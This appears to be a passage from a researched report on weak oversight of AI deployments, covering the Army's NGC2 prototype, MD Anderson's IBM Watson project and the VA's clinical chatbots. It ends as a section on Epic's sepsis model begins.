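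On September 5, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's authorizing official for the prototype, described its security problems in an internal memo. Any authorized user could open all the system's applications and data, regardless of clearance or job requirements, and the system did not log what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still awaiting assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. Stone (2025) reported these findings for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

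Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. If the memo is right, someone bypassed the gate by putting applications onto the platform before the required reviews.

When the memo became public in early October, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the developers had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this statement did not cover the rest of the system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. On October 3, four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Reuters that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and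 that perhaps one application still had vulnerabilities. Garciga also expected the Army to grant a continuous authority to operate, possibly within a week, to the Palantir cloud service that the network relied on.

This was fast for military software, and it supports the view that a new system can improve quickly once someone points out its faults. But the evidence for the repairs comes from the people responsible for the program. Neither Garciga nor Anduril explained to Reuters how the access controls and logging had changed, and the problems with those were more basic than a flaw in a single application.

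The Army meanwhile continued its exercises, and soldiers first tried the prototype's basic functions in the Ivy Sting series in late September. Public reports do not show whether an official signed a risk acceptance for that exercise. A training range in Colorado was a much safer place to find faults than Somalia had been for Maven. Exposing classified data would still have been serious, because an adversary who got into the prototype unnoticed might have stayed there until the Army used it in war.

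By the summer of 2026, Army officials were telling reporters at a large exercise in the Mojave Desert that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before joining the network, and that scans continued afterwards. During recent testing, monitoring tools had detected one application behaving strangely and automatically isolated it while investigators checked it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army leaders also said that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning. That is hard to reconcile with Chiulli's memo from a year earlier, which said the Army could not see what users were doing.

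During the exercise, some soldiers also lost access to parts of the system when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested the system, called it "ready but not done".

Independent evidence is mixed. The Army's test command, which is separate from the program office, reported that an exercise in January and February 2026 had validated key capabilities but had not tested the communications links at their limit. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) says later tests would examine the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats. GAO approved of how the Army used soldiers' feedback, but it found no detailed schedule for equipping units after 2027 and no estimate of the full cost, although the Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026 alone. The Pentagon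 agreed to produce both.

In September 2026, III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for the prototype under a new fielding process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). This makes any failure of the prototype more serious, because the unit cannot easily return to its old network.

### The case for moving faster

Reformers argue that approvals that take up to three years and are repeated for each new unit put soldiers at risk by leaving them with worse tools. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should tolerate more failed or imperfect purchases so that troops face less danger in battle.

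Some of the reformers' best examples come from NGC2. Anduril reported that soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions with its system beside crews using the old one, and that the crews using its system fired in seconds while the others had delays. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but such a difference could decide who survives an artillery duel. An early version of the tablet software also made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords in combat gloves and moving vehicles, a requirement that a security reviewer at a desk might well have approved. Commanders pressed the vendors to replace it with a single login while keeping other protections in the background.

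Reformers also object to checking only at the end. Ellis asked reporters to imagine building the whole network and then taking it apart for security scans, which would "take forever". Anduril's Zach Kramer made a similar argument in Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), saying the company was not waiting to build a perfect system before rolling it out. Reviewers who work beside developers can find flaws while they are still easy to fix. They can also keep checking software that changes every week, whereas a one-time approval may cover a version no longer in use.

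GAO, which has no stake in selling the software, agrees with part of this. In December 2025 it recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of its 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. But testers who join a program at the start and stay with it must spend more time on each program, and Hegseth had removed most of the Director's staff six months earlier.

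The critics' main argument is that if independent testers do not find the remaining faults, soldiers may, possibly under fire. Program staff and vendors also test their products, but their careers and revenue depend on the results. Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cut could speed up fielding but warned that it could remove critical independent oversight.

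Critics have little reason to object to removing a duplicate review or bringing testers in early, since both can save time without losing information. The main dispute is over releasing a system before anyone independent has tried to break it. Chiulli's memo supports the critics on this point, because the fast repairs began with an official who had the authority to examine the system and was willing to write down what was wrong.

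Outside critics may also find it harder to be heard. In February 2026 the under secretary of the Army, Michael Obadal, warned companies against taking complaints about NGC2 to Congress and called such negativity "a non-starter". He asked them to bring concerns to the Army instead, saying that mixed messages create doubt and so slow delivery, according to Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry* (2026). The Army has reason to be wary, since companies do disparage their competitors, but companies also understand the technology well enough to notice real defects. Congress also controls the program's money. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the defense bill of December 2025 held back half of NGC2's development funds until the Army sent lawmakers a report.

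### What auditors and Congress found in 2026

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the staff cuts limited how deeply and widely the testing office could oversee weapon programs. Only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs were on the office's oversight list, although Congress had given it $10.6 million to watch more of them. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon that had done so, but this is weak evidence that the cuts were safe, because they were barely a year old and many of the programs that lost oversight have not yet faced combat.

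Outsiders may also have trouble learning of a failure. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the 2026 spending act, but the office had not done so by May. By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) released a letter in which members of the Senate and House armed services committees asked Hegseth to restore the reports, reverse the cuts and produce the analysis behind the cuts.

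In a separate review of AI use in October, GAO found that the Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees both adoption and responsible use, lacked staff to oversee responsible use and had not defined roles for the forum where officials settle questions about it. The office had filled three of its 10 authorized responsible-AI positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one use each, a sample too small to represent the whole department. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output, according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*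 (EconoTimes, 2026).

The policy has not always led to fast deployment either. Hegseth announced in January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the Pentagon's networks. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the department's AI portal on August 31.

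## MD Anderson and IBM Watson: a clinical AI project outside IT governance

A champion who cannot change the rules, as Hegseth could at the Pentagon, can still argue that they do not cover the project. Lynda Chin, a cancer researcher, made this argument about the Oncology Expert Advisor, an AI system that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began developing with IBM in 2012. Chin, who was married to the center's president, Ronald DePinho, considered the system research and did not put it through MD Anderson's approval process for information technology (IT) projects. MD Anderson spent more than $62 million on the system and put it on hold in 2016, when it was still not in clinical use.

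### From a leukemia pilot to a $62 million project

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two *Jeopardy!* champions on the television quiz show. Chin approached IBM with the idea of using it to improve cancer treatment. The Advisor would take in medical literature, research data and patients' records, then suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. According to the trade magazine CIO, it was meant to help community oncologists provide the same level of care as doctors at MD Anderson.

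The first contract, signed in June 2012, cost $2.4 million and covered a pilot for patients with a lower-risk form of myelodysplastic syndrome, a blood cancer. The project later expanded to five more types of leukemia and then lung cancer, and MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times. The hospital paid for the work, although technology companies often fund such projects themselves, according to Engadget (2017).

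MD Anderson and IBM announced the project at a news conference in October 2013, as part of the center's Moon Shots Program against cancer (The Texas Tribune, 2013). Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* stated that doctors at MD Anderson "are using" the tool. In June 2015 a leukemia specialist there told The Washington Post that Watson's ability to summarize a patient's history was "amazing" and better than his own.

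Chin had left two months earlier for a senior post at the University of Texas System, to which MD Anderson belongs. In 2016 the hospital replaced its electronic medical records system, ClinicStation, with one from Epic. The Advisor's pilots had run on ClinicStation, and nobody updated the Advisor to work with the Epic system. IBM ended its support for the pilot on September 1, 2016.

### What the auditors found

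The university system's auditors examined the project that fall. Their 48-page special review of how MD Anderson bought and paid for the work is dated January 31, 2017. According to a summary in the University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report* (2017), the auditors concluded that MD Anderson's standard procedures were sufficient but "were not consistently applied".

MD Anderson had paid about $39 million to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which was supposed to write a business plan for the product. PwC's share started at less than $3 million. The $62.1 million total excludes the hospital's own staff time, technology and administration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*.

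Only one of the project's seven service agreements went through competitive bidding. The other six were worth $51.4 million, and nobody had formally justified and approved the lack of competition for two of them. Staff told the auditors they recalled an "understanding" that MD Anderson would hire IBM because Watson was proprietary and the center would have exclusive use of it. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* observes that IBM does not seem to have shared this understanding. One stated purpose of the first contract was to learn how the work might feed into a cancer product that IBM was already developing with the insurer WellPoint.

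Chin also signed a change order, which alters an existing contract, without the authority to do so. She said this was "genuinely a mistake" that people quickly noticed and corrected.

The university's Board of Regents must approve large contracts. CIO reports that almost all the spending went ahead without board approval, though Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a request from the project's leaders to the regents for $14 million to add the five leukemias. Ars Technica reports that some fees fell just below the amount that required board approval. This pattern is suspicious, but it does not prove that anyone was avoiding the board. The project also spent donations before they arrived, which left it with a deficit of $11.59 million.

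The auditors then sampled ten invoices and could confirm proper review and approval for two. For three more, they found email discussions but no evidence that staff had followed the required steps. Staff remembered approving another four verbally but had no documentation, and the evidence for the last was inconclusive. MD Anderson had paid some invoices in full whether or not the contractor had delivered the agreed services, and had left others unpaid long after the work was complete.

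Chin had not sought approval for the Advisor under the IT department's development policies either. MD Anderson's rules were ambiguous about when the department had to be involved, but the auditors concluded that it should have overseen a project that relied on IT professionals. According to The Medical Republic, the auditors believed that normal IT governance would have prevented the mismanagement and possibly the project's failure. Ars Technica describes a milder suggestion, that IT leaders could have helped connect Watson to the hospital's software. This suggestion is easier to defend, because an IT committee might well have asked what would happen to the Advisor when the records system changed, but it could not have created demand for the product at other hospitals.

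### The tool's accuracy and clinical use

The auditors examined procurement and warned readers not to treat their results as an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. They reported that the Advisor was not in clinical use as of September 2016 and that nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. The IBM agreement then in force described it as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". The agreement also prohibited using the system to treat patients, except as needed for testing and evaluation, according to a passage of the audit quoted in *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*. The audit therefore gives no reason to think that the Advisor harmed a patient.

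The audit is also weak evidence that the Advisor worked. Cancer doctors told the auditors that the lung cancer version had reached nearly 90 percent accuracy in internal tests, and that it needed significant updating before further testing. IBM later said that Watson had achieved 90 percent accuracy "as reported in the state's finding", but the auditors had only repeated what staff told them. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes the figure as the rate at which the system agreed with experts. That rate does not show whether patients would do better, or whether any of the other recommendations were dangerous.

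Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a related IBM product, Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries adopted. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of that product. The product's agreement with hospitals' own specialist teams ranged from 23.2 to 95.83 percent, and was generally lower for older patients, advanced disease and hospitals with limited access to the recommended treatments. The Advisor was a different system, so these numbers do not measure its performance. But it was meant to advise doctors elsewhere, and a good result at MD Anderson alone would have been weak evidence of how well it would work for them.

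### Chin's reply and the chancellor's response

Chin rejected most of the criticism. In Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called the Advisor "an experiment" and said she had regarded it from the beginning as "an innovation research project". She had told the auditors that the work was too risky and ambitious for routine funding, and that IT governance was unsuitable because donors were paying for the project directly.

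She also said that the IT department knew all about the project, and that the chief information officer, the deputy and the chief technology officer "all were involved in our weekly meetings" and could have objected there. In her written response to the auditors, she argued that IT leaders had silently agreed with her because they never specifically asked her to follow their policies. She accused the auditors of trying to undermine her authority and of dismissing her expert opinion as the project's principal investigator without justification, and questioned their objectivity.

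Chin called the auditors' finding on the payments "inaccurate". She said her team had reviewed the deliverables and the contractors had met them, although the work no longer exactly matched contracts written 18 months earlier, which she said was normal in innovation projects. She blamed the lack of outside pilots partly on partner hospitals' limited interest. She also disputed that the Advisor was a failure, saying, "It is a success technically. It can deliver what we designed it to do." She thought a leading cancer center should invest in such tools. She said she had played no part in the project since leaving in 2015.

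William McRaven, the chancellor of the University of Texas System, agreed with her in part. He wrote that the project's "research and development nature" had inevitably caused its goals to shift, which often made the original contracts moot. But he accepted the finding that MD Anderson had paid contractors whether or not they completed the original work. He said the records were too incomplete to determine whether the contractors had met the revised milestones, and told the center to keep better records.

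McRaven's response neither proves nor refutes Chin's claim about the deliverables. A contractor can reasonably deliver something different from what a two-year-old contract describes if someone writes down the new target and checks the result against it. Doing so takes little time and would have protected both Chin and the hospital.

### When is a project really an experiment?

Chin had good reasons to call the work research. Nobody knew whether Watson could read messy medical records well enough to advise on cancer, and the team kept changing its goals as it learned. Doctors were not supposed to use Watson to treat patients. Hospitals would do very little research if they approved only software that was sure to succeed.

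The project also had a commercial purpose. Dinsmore, a harsh critic of the project, quotes a contract clause under which MD Anderson would pay IBM about one-third of the value it got from Watson, and at least $450,000 a month. The clause would have applied if the pilot became fully operational and the parties signed a production agreement. PwC was writing a business plan, and DePinho later told staff that the center had paused the project to develop "a more mature commercialization plan". An IBM representative quoted by the Texas Medical Center (2014) spoke of reshaping how researchers work and how doctors practice medicine. A project can be both commercial and research, as for-profit drug trials are, so Dinsmore's conclusion that the Advisor was a commercial venture is too simple.

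Chin's argument is weak because research status doesn't settle whether the IT department should review a project. The security and compatibility risks that IT reviewers look for begin when software connects to real patient records, whether the purpose is research or care. A leak would expose the same patients in both cases, even if a donor paid for the server. Calling the Advisor research therefore reclassified it for IT governance, even if the description was accurate.

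Approval for clinical use can wait longer. A team that runs a model on old records needs permission to use the data and a security review, but it does not yet need to show that the model's advice is safe. The same is true of a silent trial, because no clinician sees the model's predictions. Once the model's output might change how a doctor treats a patient, the project needs either clinical approval or a study with a protocol, ethical oversight and patients' consent. This requirement would also apply to a product that its backers call a search tool.

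The Advisor may have come close to that point. The specialist who praised it in 2015 had evidently seen its summaries of patients' histories, but it is unclear whether those summaries affected anyone's treatment. The ban on clinical use in the later IBM agreement suggests that the final gate would have held. The project ended before reaching that gate, so Chin's team had passed only the earlier ones, which control spending and connections to hospital systems.

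At least one of the earlier checks did slow the project. Chin told the auditors that compliance and security reviews of the project's cloud database took so long that they prevented pilots at partner hospitals. Dinsmore doubts this, because the team had 30 months between the regents' approval of outside pilots and IBM's withdrawal. He suspects that the system failed those reviews, but offers no direct evidence.

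### Saying no to the president's wife

If Chin's account of the weekly meetings is right, she did not hide the project from the IT department. But attending a weekly meeting is not the same as approving a project, since it doesn't require anyone to examine the security plan or sign anything. Her account is also awkward for the department, because it leaves unexplained why three of its senior leaders would watch a project bypass their process for years without insisting that she follow it.

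Chin's marriage to DePinho is an obvious possible reason the IT leaders stood aside. He ran the institution where they worked and publicly supported the project, so refusing Chin may have looked risky, because any appeal would probably have ended with him. That risk could have existed even if DePinho threatened no one and didn't know about the disagreement. This is an inference, however. The press accounts of the audit do not include the IT leaders' explanation, and none reports that DePinho told them to stand aside. They may have agreed with Chin that the Advisor was research.

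An earlier controversy could have made them more cautious. In 2012 a state cancer agency awarded $20 million to a project involving Chin without a scientific review, then rescinded the grant after an outcry and several resignations. The agency made the mistake, but The Cancer Letter's *Standard Procedures Discarded in Review Of $20 Million in Texas Funds* also included an interview headlined with the claim that MD Anderson's provost "had no say". An IT manager who remembered this might have doubted that an objection would do much good.

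The people who objected publicly were auditors from the university system, who did not answer to DePinho. They criticized Chin even though she was by then a senior official in their own organization. But they came in after MD Anderson had spent the money.

After the audit, DePinho praised the project's "pioneering accomplishments" in a message to staff, and he resigned soon afterwards. CIO presented his resignation as a consequence of the Watson project. The center had larger financial problems at the time, including a $405 million cost that it attributed to the switch to Epic.

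Chin's marriage to the president may also explain less than it seems to, because staff at MD Anderson Cancer Center apparently missed a required IT approval on another project without his family's involvement. An equipment committee approved ChemLine, a laboratory automation project, in October 2015, six months after Chin left. The process required approval of IT funding. Internal auditors later found that the project's staff had talked to the IT department, but they found no evidence that anyone had approved the funding. An incoming IT director discovered the gap only the following March.

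## Veterans' hospitals: chat tools released without clinical safeguards

At MD Anderson, Lynda Chin argued that a clinical AI project could skip IT governance because it was research. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to veterans, made a similar argument about two AI chatbots. They compared the chatbots to search engines and did not apply the safeguards that federal rules require when AI has a significant effect on health.

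The chatbots are VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. VA authorizes staff to enter patients' information into both. For example, a clinician can paste in a visit transcript and ask for a draft entry for the medical record. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026) concluded that VA had given clinical staff these tools without oversight or safeguards for clinical use. The inspector general, an independent watchdog within the department, did not report that the chatbots had harmed any patient, but VA had almost no means of detecting such harm.

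### How the chatbots reached clinicians

Two small teams led the work. Charles Worthington, VA's chief AI officer, ran one from the department's technology office. The other was the National AI Institute, a three-person team in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs VA's hospitals. The VA Office of Inspector General's preliminary memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attributed VA's AI efforts in health care to an "informal collaboration" between the chief AI officer and the institute's acting director. Evan Carey was the acting director in September 2025, when he and Worthington appeared at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Veterans’ Affairs' *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

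Worthington told the hearing that every VA employee now had access to a secure generative AI tool. He later wrote that he had helped raise access from less than 1 percent of employees to all of them in one year, according to MeriTalk's *VA CTO, CAIO Charles Worthington Departs Agency* (2026).

The chatbots did undergo some review. Worthington testified that an AI system, like any other system, needs an authority to operate before VA puts veterans' data into it. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Building the Future* (2025) reports that VA had also created a faster route to an initial authorization, within 60 days. This review covers security and privacy, so passing it does not show that a drafted note is accurate. Staff could easily miss the difference, since the department's library training slides introduced the tool as "VA GPT (Approved by VA!)".

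The National Center for Patient Safety, which helps oversee the hospitals' safety programs, had no part in the release. Its AI lead told the inspector general that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness". The center had met once with the office that houses the National AI Institute, but its other attempts to connect had not led to a joint working group. In 2025 the center also requested adding AI to the list of causes in the system where staff report medical errors. VA shares that system with the Defense Health Agency, and the two reached no formal decision.

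In July 2023, the teams behind the release, the National AI Institute and the technology office, jointly warned that generative AI could bring "new risks and unknown consequences" for veterans' privacy and safety. VA's guidance on appropriate clinical use of VA GPT was still a draft when the inspector general cited it in January 2026, months after the tool had become available to everyone.

### What the high-impact label requires

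Under federal rules in the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect health and safety, among other things. The office presumes that a use is high-impact when the output is a principal basis for diagnosing, treating or assessing the risk of patients. An official who thinks a particular use in these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must generally publish a summary of the decision.

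The label requires seven minimum practices. Before release, the agency must test the system against realistic outcomes and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects in writing. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The official accepting the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign. After release, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a way to appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop it.

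These rules allow for urgent cases. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it each year. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies had until April 2026 to document the seven practices, so VA had not missed that deadline when the inspector general finished collecting evidence in February.

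VA never labeled the chatbots high-impact, so it needed neither a waiver nor a pilot exemption to release them without these practices. The inspector general's report mentions no written determination explaining why the label did not apply. VA may have believed that a general-purpose chatbot fell outside the categories presumed to be high-impact and so needed no such document.

The budget office also gives one person two jobs that can conflict. It told agencies to appoint a chief AI officer "to champion their agency's AI goals", and it made the same officer responsible for compliance, waivers and deciding how the agency identifies high-impact uses. So at VA, the official responsible for spreading AI quickly also ran the process that could have slowed it down. Nobody asked the patient safety center for a second opinion, which it could have provided.

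### Two tools that write clinical notes

By contrast, VA applied requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring to another note-writing tool, Ambient AI Scribe, while it was still a pilot. The scribe listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinician's note. VA classified it as affecting rights and safety in 2024 and as high-impact in 2025, after new rules merged the older categories. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, the merger kept the earlier requirements for these safeguards.

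Air Force Times reported that VA classified most of the AI uses in its 2025 inventory, 215 of 367, as high-impact.

The scribe and the chatbots differ in ways that could justify treating them differently. The scribe records patients' voices and has a single clinical purpose that a team can test. A chatbot's output depends on what each user asks, and an unnamed VA AI leader told the VA Office of Inspector General that the chatbots "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". The budget office also tells agencies to match their precautions to the risk of a tool's intended use, so light checks might have been enough if VA intended the chatbots for office work.

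But VA also encouraged clinical use. The two AI teams gave presentations on generative AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documentation with VA GPT. After that, VA could hardly call note-writing an unintended use. Because the federal rules apply to individual uses, VA could have let staff draft emails and reports with the chatbots immediately and held back clinical notes until someone had tested that use.

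The budget office says that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. VA could still have argued that a draft note is not a principal basis for treatment, because a clinician reads it first. This argument has some merit, but it applies equally to the scribe, which VA did label high-impact.

VA's leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for how they used them. The comparison fits some questions. A doctor who asks for the usual treatment for gout could find it in a reference work, and VA does not test every reference work on its own patients. Carey told the House hearing that VA clinicians had tools for this kind of general advice, but did not name them.

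The search engine analogy fits note-writing badly. A search engine finds pages that someone else wrote, whereas a chatbot combines and rewrites its sources to make new text. The VA Office of Inspector General called the analogy "flawed" for this reason. Neither chatbot could search the web at the time of the review, so their knowledge was not current. A drafted note can also enter the patient's permanent record. Another doctor who did not attend the visit may later rely on it without knowing that a chatbot wrote the first draft, and has no way to notice a symptom that the chatbot left out.

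### How clinicians used the chatbots

The inspector general's team began its review on October 14, 2025, stopped for more than three weeks during a government shutdown, and finished its analysis on February 5, 2026. It read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders in the health administration and the technology office. The team also used Copilot Chat to go through its evidence, with prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the original material. VA provided no comparable control over the prompts clinicians used for patients' notes.

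VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the chatbots, so the team looked for indirect evidence in an app that two VA employees had built for colleagues to share prompts. The team classified 79 of the app's 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing a patient's care and 6 for other purposes. This is good evidence that staff wanted the chatbots to do a scribe's job. But the people who share prompts are probably enthusiasts, and a prompt may have been used once by one doctor or every day by hundreds.

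The inspector general also counted active users on two online discussion sites about AI over 90 days, finding 10,997 on one and 4,835 on the other. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chatbots. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026) suggests that this number probably came from adding the two figures. The sum would count anyone active on both sites twice, and it could include people who read about AI without using it on patients.

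The review contains no error rates for VA's own tools. It cites Elham Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical documentation, which found false or invented content at a rate of 1.5 percent and judged 44 percent of those errors to be major, meaning they could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5 percent of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17 percent of those omissions were major. At these rates, if each visit produced 50 relevant sentences, there would be about one major omission for every three or four notes.

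VA's rates could be better or worse, because they depend heavily on the prompt. Clinicians may also catch many of the errors. The inspector general does not compare the chatbots' notes with notes that doctors write unaided, which also contain mistakes and omissions, so the study does not show that the chatbots made VA's records less accurate.

### Did the chatbots harm anyone?

The inspector general's January memo describes a "potential patient safety risk", but neither it nor the June report identifies a patient harmed by the chatbots. The team searched VA's medical error and near-miss reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI.

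The lack of reported incidents is very weak evidence that the chatbots were safe. The reporting system had no category for AI, and a manager might file an error under its outcome, such as a wrong dose, without recording that a chatbot had drafted the note. The patient safety center's AI lead told the VA Office of Inspector General, "It's very tricky. We don't have the best answer yet." VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, so it could not check them. VA hospitals had been using other kinds of AI for years, including devices that help find growths during colonoscopies, yet the system held no reports of even a near miss involving any of them. This suggests that staff were not recording AI's part in incidents.

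At the September hearing, Worthington said that VA's health care system was "particularly well designed" to monitor AI because it already monitored other kinds of care. A hospital with a strong reporting system should notice many mistakes, whatever their cause. But to fix a faulty prompt, VA needs to know that several mistakes came from it.

After the January memo, VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told Nextgov/FCW that clinicians used AI only for support and that VA staff always made the decisions about care (*VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases*, 2026). His statement addresses the fear that a chatbot might choose a treatment by itself, but not the risk that a doctor might make a poor decision after reading an inaccurate note.

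### The case for releasing the chatbots quickly

Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a plausible case for speed. Clinicians spend hours on paperwork, and the department reported in its October 2025 strategy that VA GPT saved each user two to three hours a week for $1.25 a month. More than 100,000 employees had joined by then. If each saved ten hours a month, as the department also estimated, the total would be about a million hours a month. These estimates rely on users' own reports and cover all kinds of work, so they do not measure how much time clinicians saved on notes after accounting for corrections. Even a fraction of that saving would be valuable, and a year of testing would have delayed it.

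Worthington also argued at the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing that "we cannot wait, because AI is here, whether we are ready or not." Suppliers were adding AI to products VA already bought, so he wanted standard tools that every hospital could use. Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was excited by AI's potential but not convinced that VA was ready to deploy it.

VA leaders told the inspector general in interviews that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to minimize unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This closely resembles a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget, which ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to let officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level.

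However, the budget office wanted those officials to be "trained and accountable", and it wanted their signatures for high-impact uses. An individual doctor is a poor substitute because a doctor can check one note against one visit but cannot measure how often a prompt fails across thousands of patients. The leaders were right that VA could not test every prompt its staff might invent, but it could have tested and recommended a few good ones for common kinds of notes, starting with the 56 that staff had already shared.

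The inspector general criticized leaders' decisions about oversight. The clinicians were using tools that their employer had authorized and taught them to use, but FedScoop wrongly attributed the haste to them in its headline, *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*.

Another argument for fast release is that clinicians who cannot get an approved chatbot will use an unapproved one, which could expose patients' histories to an outside company without the hospital's knowledge. The inspector general does not report that VA's leaders gave this reason, and neither of the two reports measures unapproved use at VA. Testing the argument would require knowing how many clinicians used outside chatbots before VA released its own, and how many stopped afterwards. The rapid growth of VA GPT shows that staff wanted such a tool, but not that they would have used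 an unapproved one without it.

Even if many people would otherwise have used public chatbots, that justifies only part of what VA did. An approved chatbot protects patients' privacy better than a public one, which is a good reason to provide it soon, but it can still leave a drug allergy out of a note. Tested prompts, a way to report errors and early involvement of the patient safety center would have reduced that risk without sending anyone back to a public chatbot.

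### The recommendations and what has changed

The VA Office of Inspector General made three recommendations in June 2026. The first was for the under secretary for health, who heads the Veterans Health Administration, to define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed and who oversees them. The second was to evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chatbots. The third was to build monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs and train staff to report AI-related events. The inspector general did not ask VA to withdraw the chatbots in the meantime.

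John Bartrum, then the under secretary, agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. He aimed to complete all three by April 2027, about 19 months after Worthington told Congress that every employee had access. The planned guidance will cover testing before deployment, impact assessments, continued monitoring and penalties for misusing the tools. The two offices that released the chatbots without safeguards, the National AI Institute and the chief AI officer's team, co-chair the working group that will write the guidance. They must work with a separate AI assessment subcommittee, which now includes a representative of the patient safety center.

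That seat was one of several changes after the January memo. The center also planned to add an AI category to the error-reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, and to teach staff to recognize and report when AI contributed to an incident. By May it had supplied safety information for VA to include with upcoming AI products. Meanwhile, VA has given Copilot Chat access to web search, which may make the tool's answers more current but does not test the notes the tool writes.

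Several of the people responsible have left. Worthington stepped down in March 2026, and MeriTalk reported that Kimberly McManus, the deputy for AI, became acting chief AI officer. McManus had co-written a 2023 position paper calling for "clear guidance and guardrails", and the inspector general cites that call. Bartrum resigned in July, less than two months after signing the response. His acting successor, John Figueroa, told staff that adopting tools such as the scribe remained a priority, according to FedScoop's *VA taps familiar face as acting health secretary overseeing EHR work*.

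The scribe, with its safeguards, had reached more than 2,500 clinicians by March. In September, VA was preparing to expand it gradually after successful pilots and seeking a department-wide contract (Robles, 2026, *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*). In November, Bureaucracy Times still gave April 2027 as the target date for the chatbots' safeguards.

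## Sepsis alerts: what hospitals miss when they skip local validation

The Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of US hospitals with far less visible backing than the chatbots at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had two small teams behind them. It warns clinicians that a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. The first version did much worse in independent tests than its developer had reported, and the best-known of those tests appeared only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

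### How the model reached hospitals

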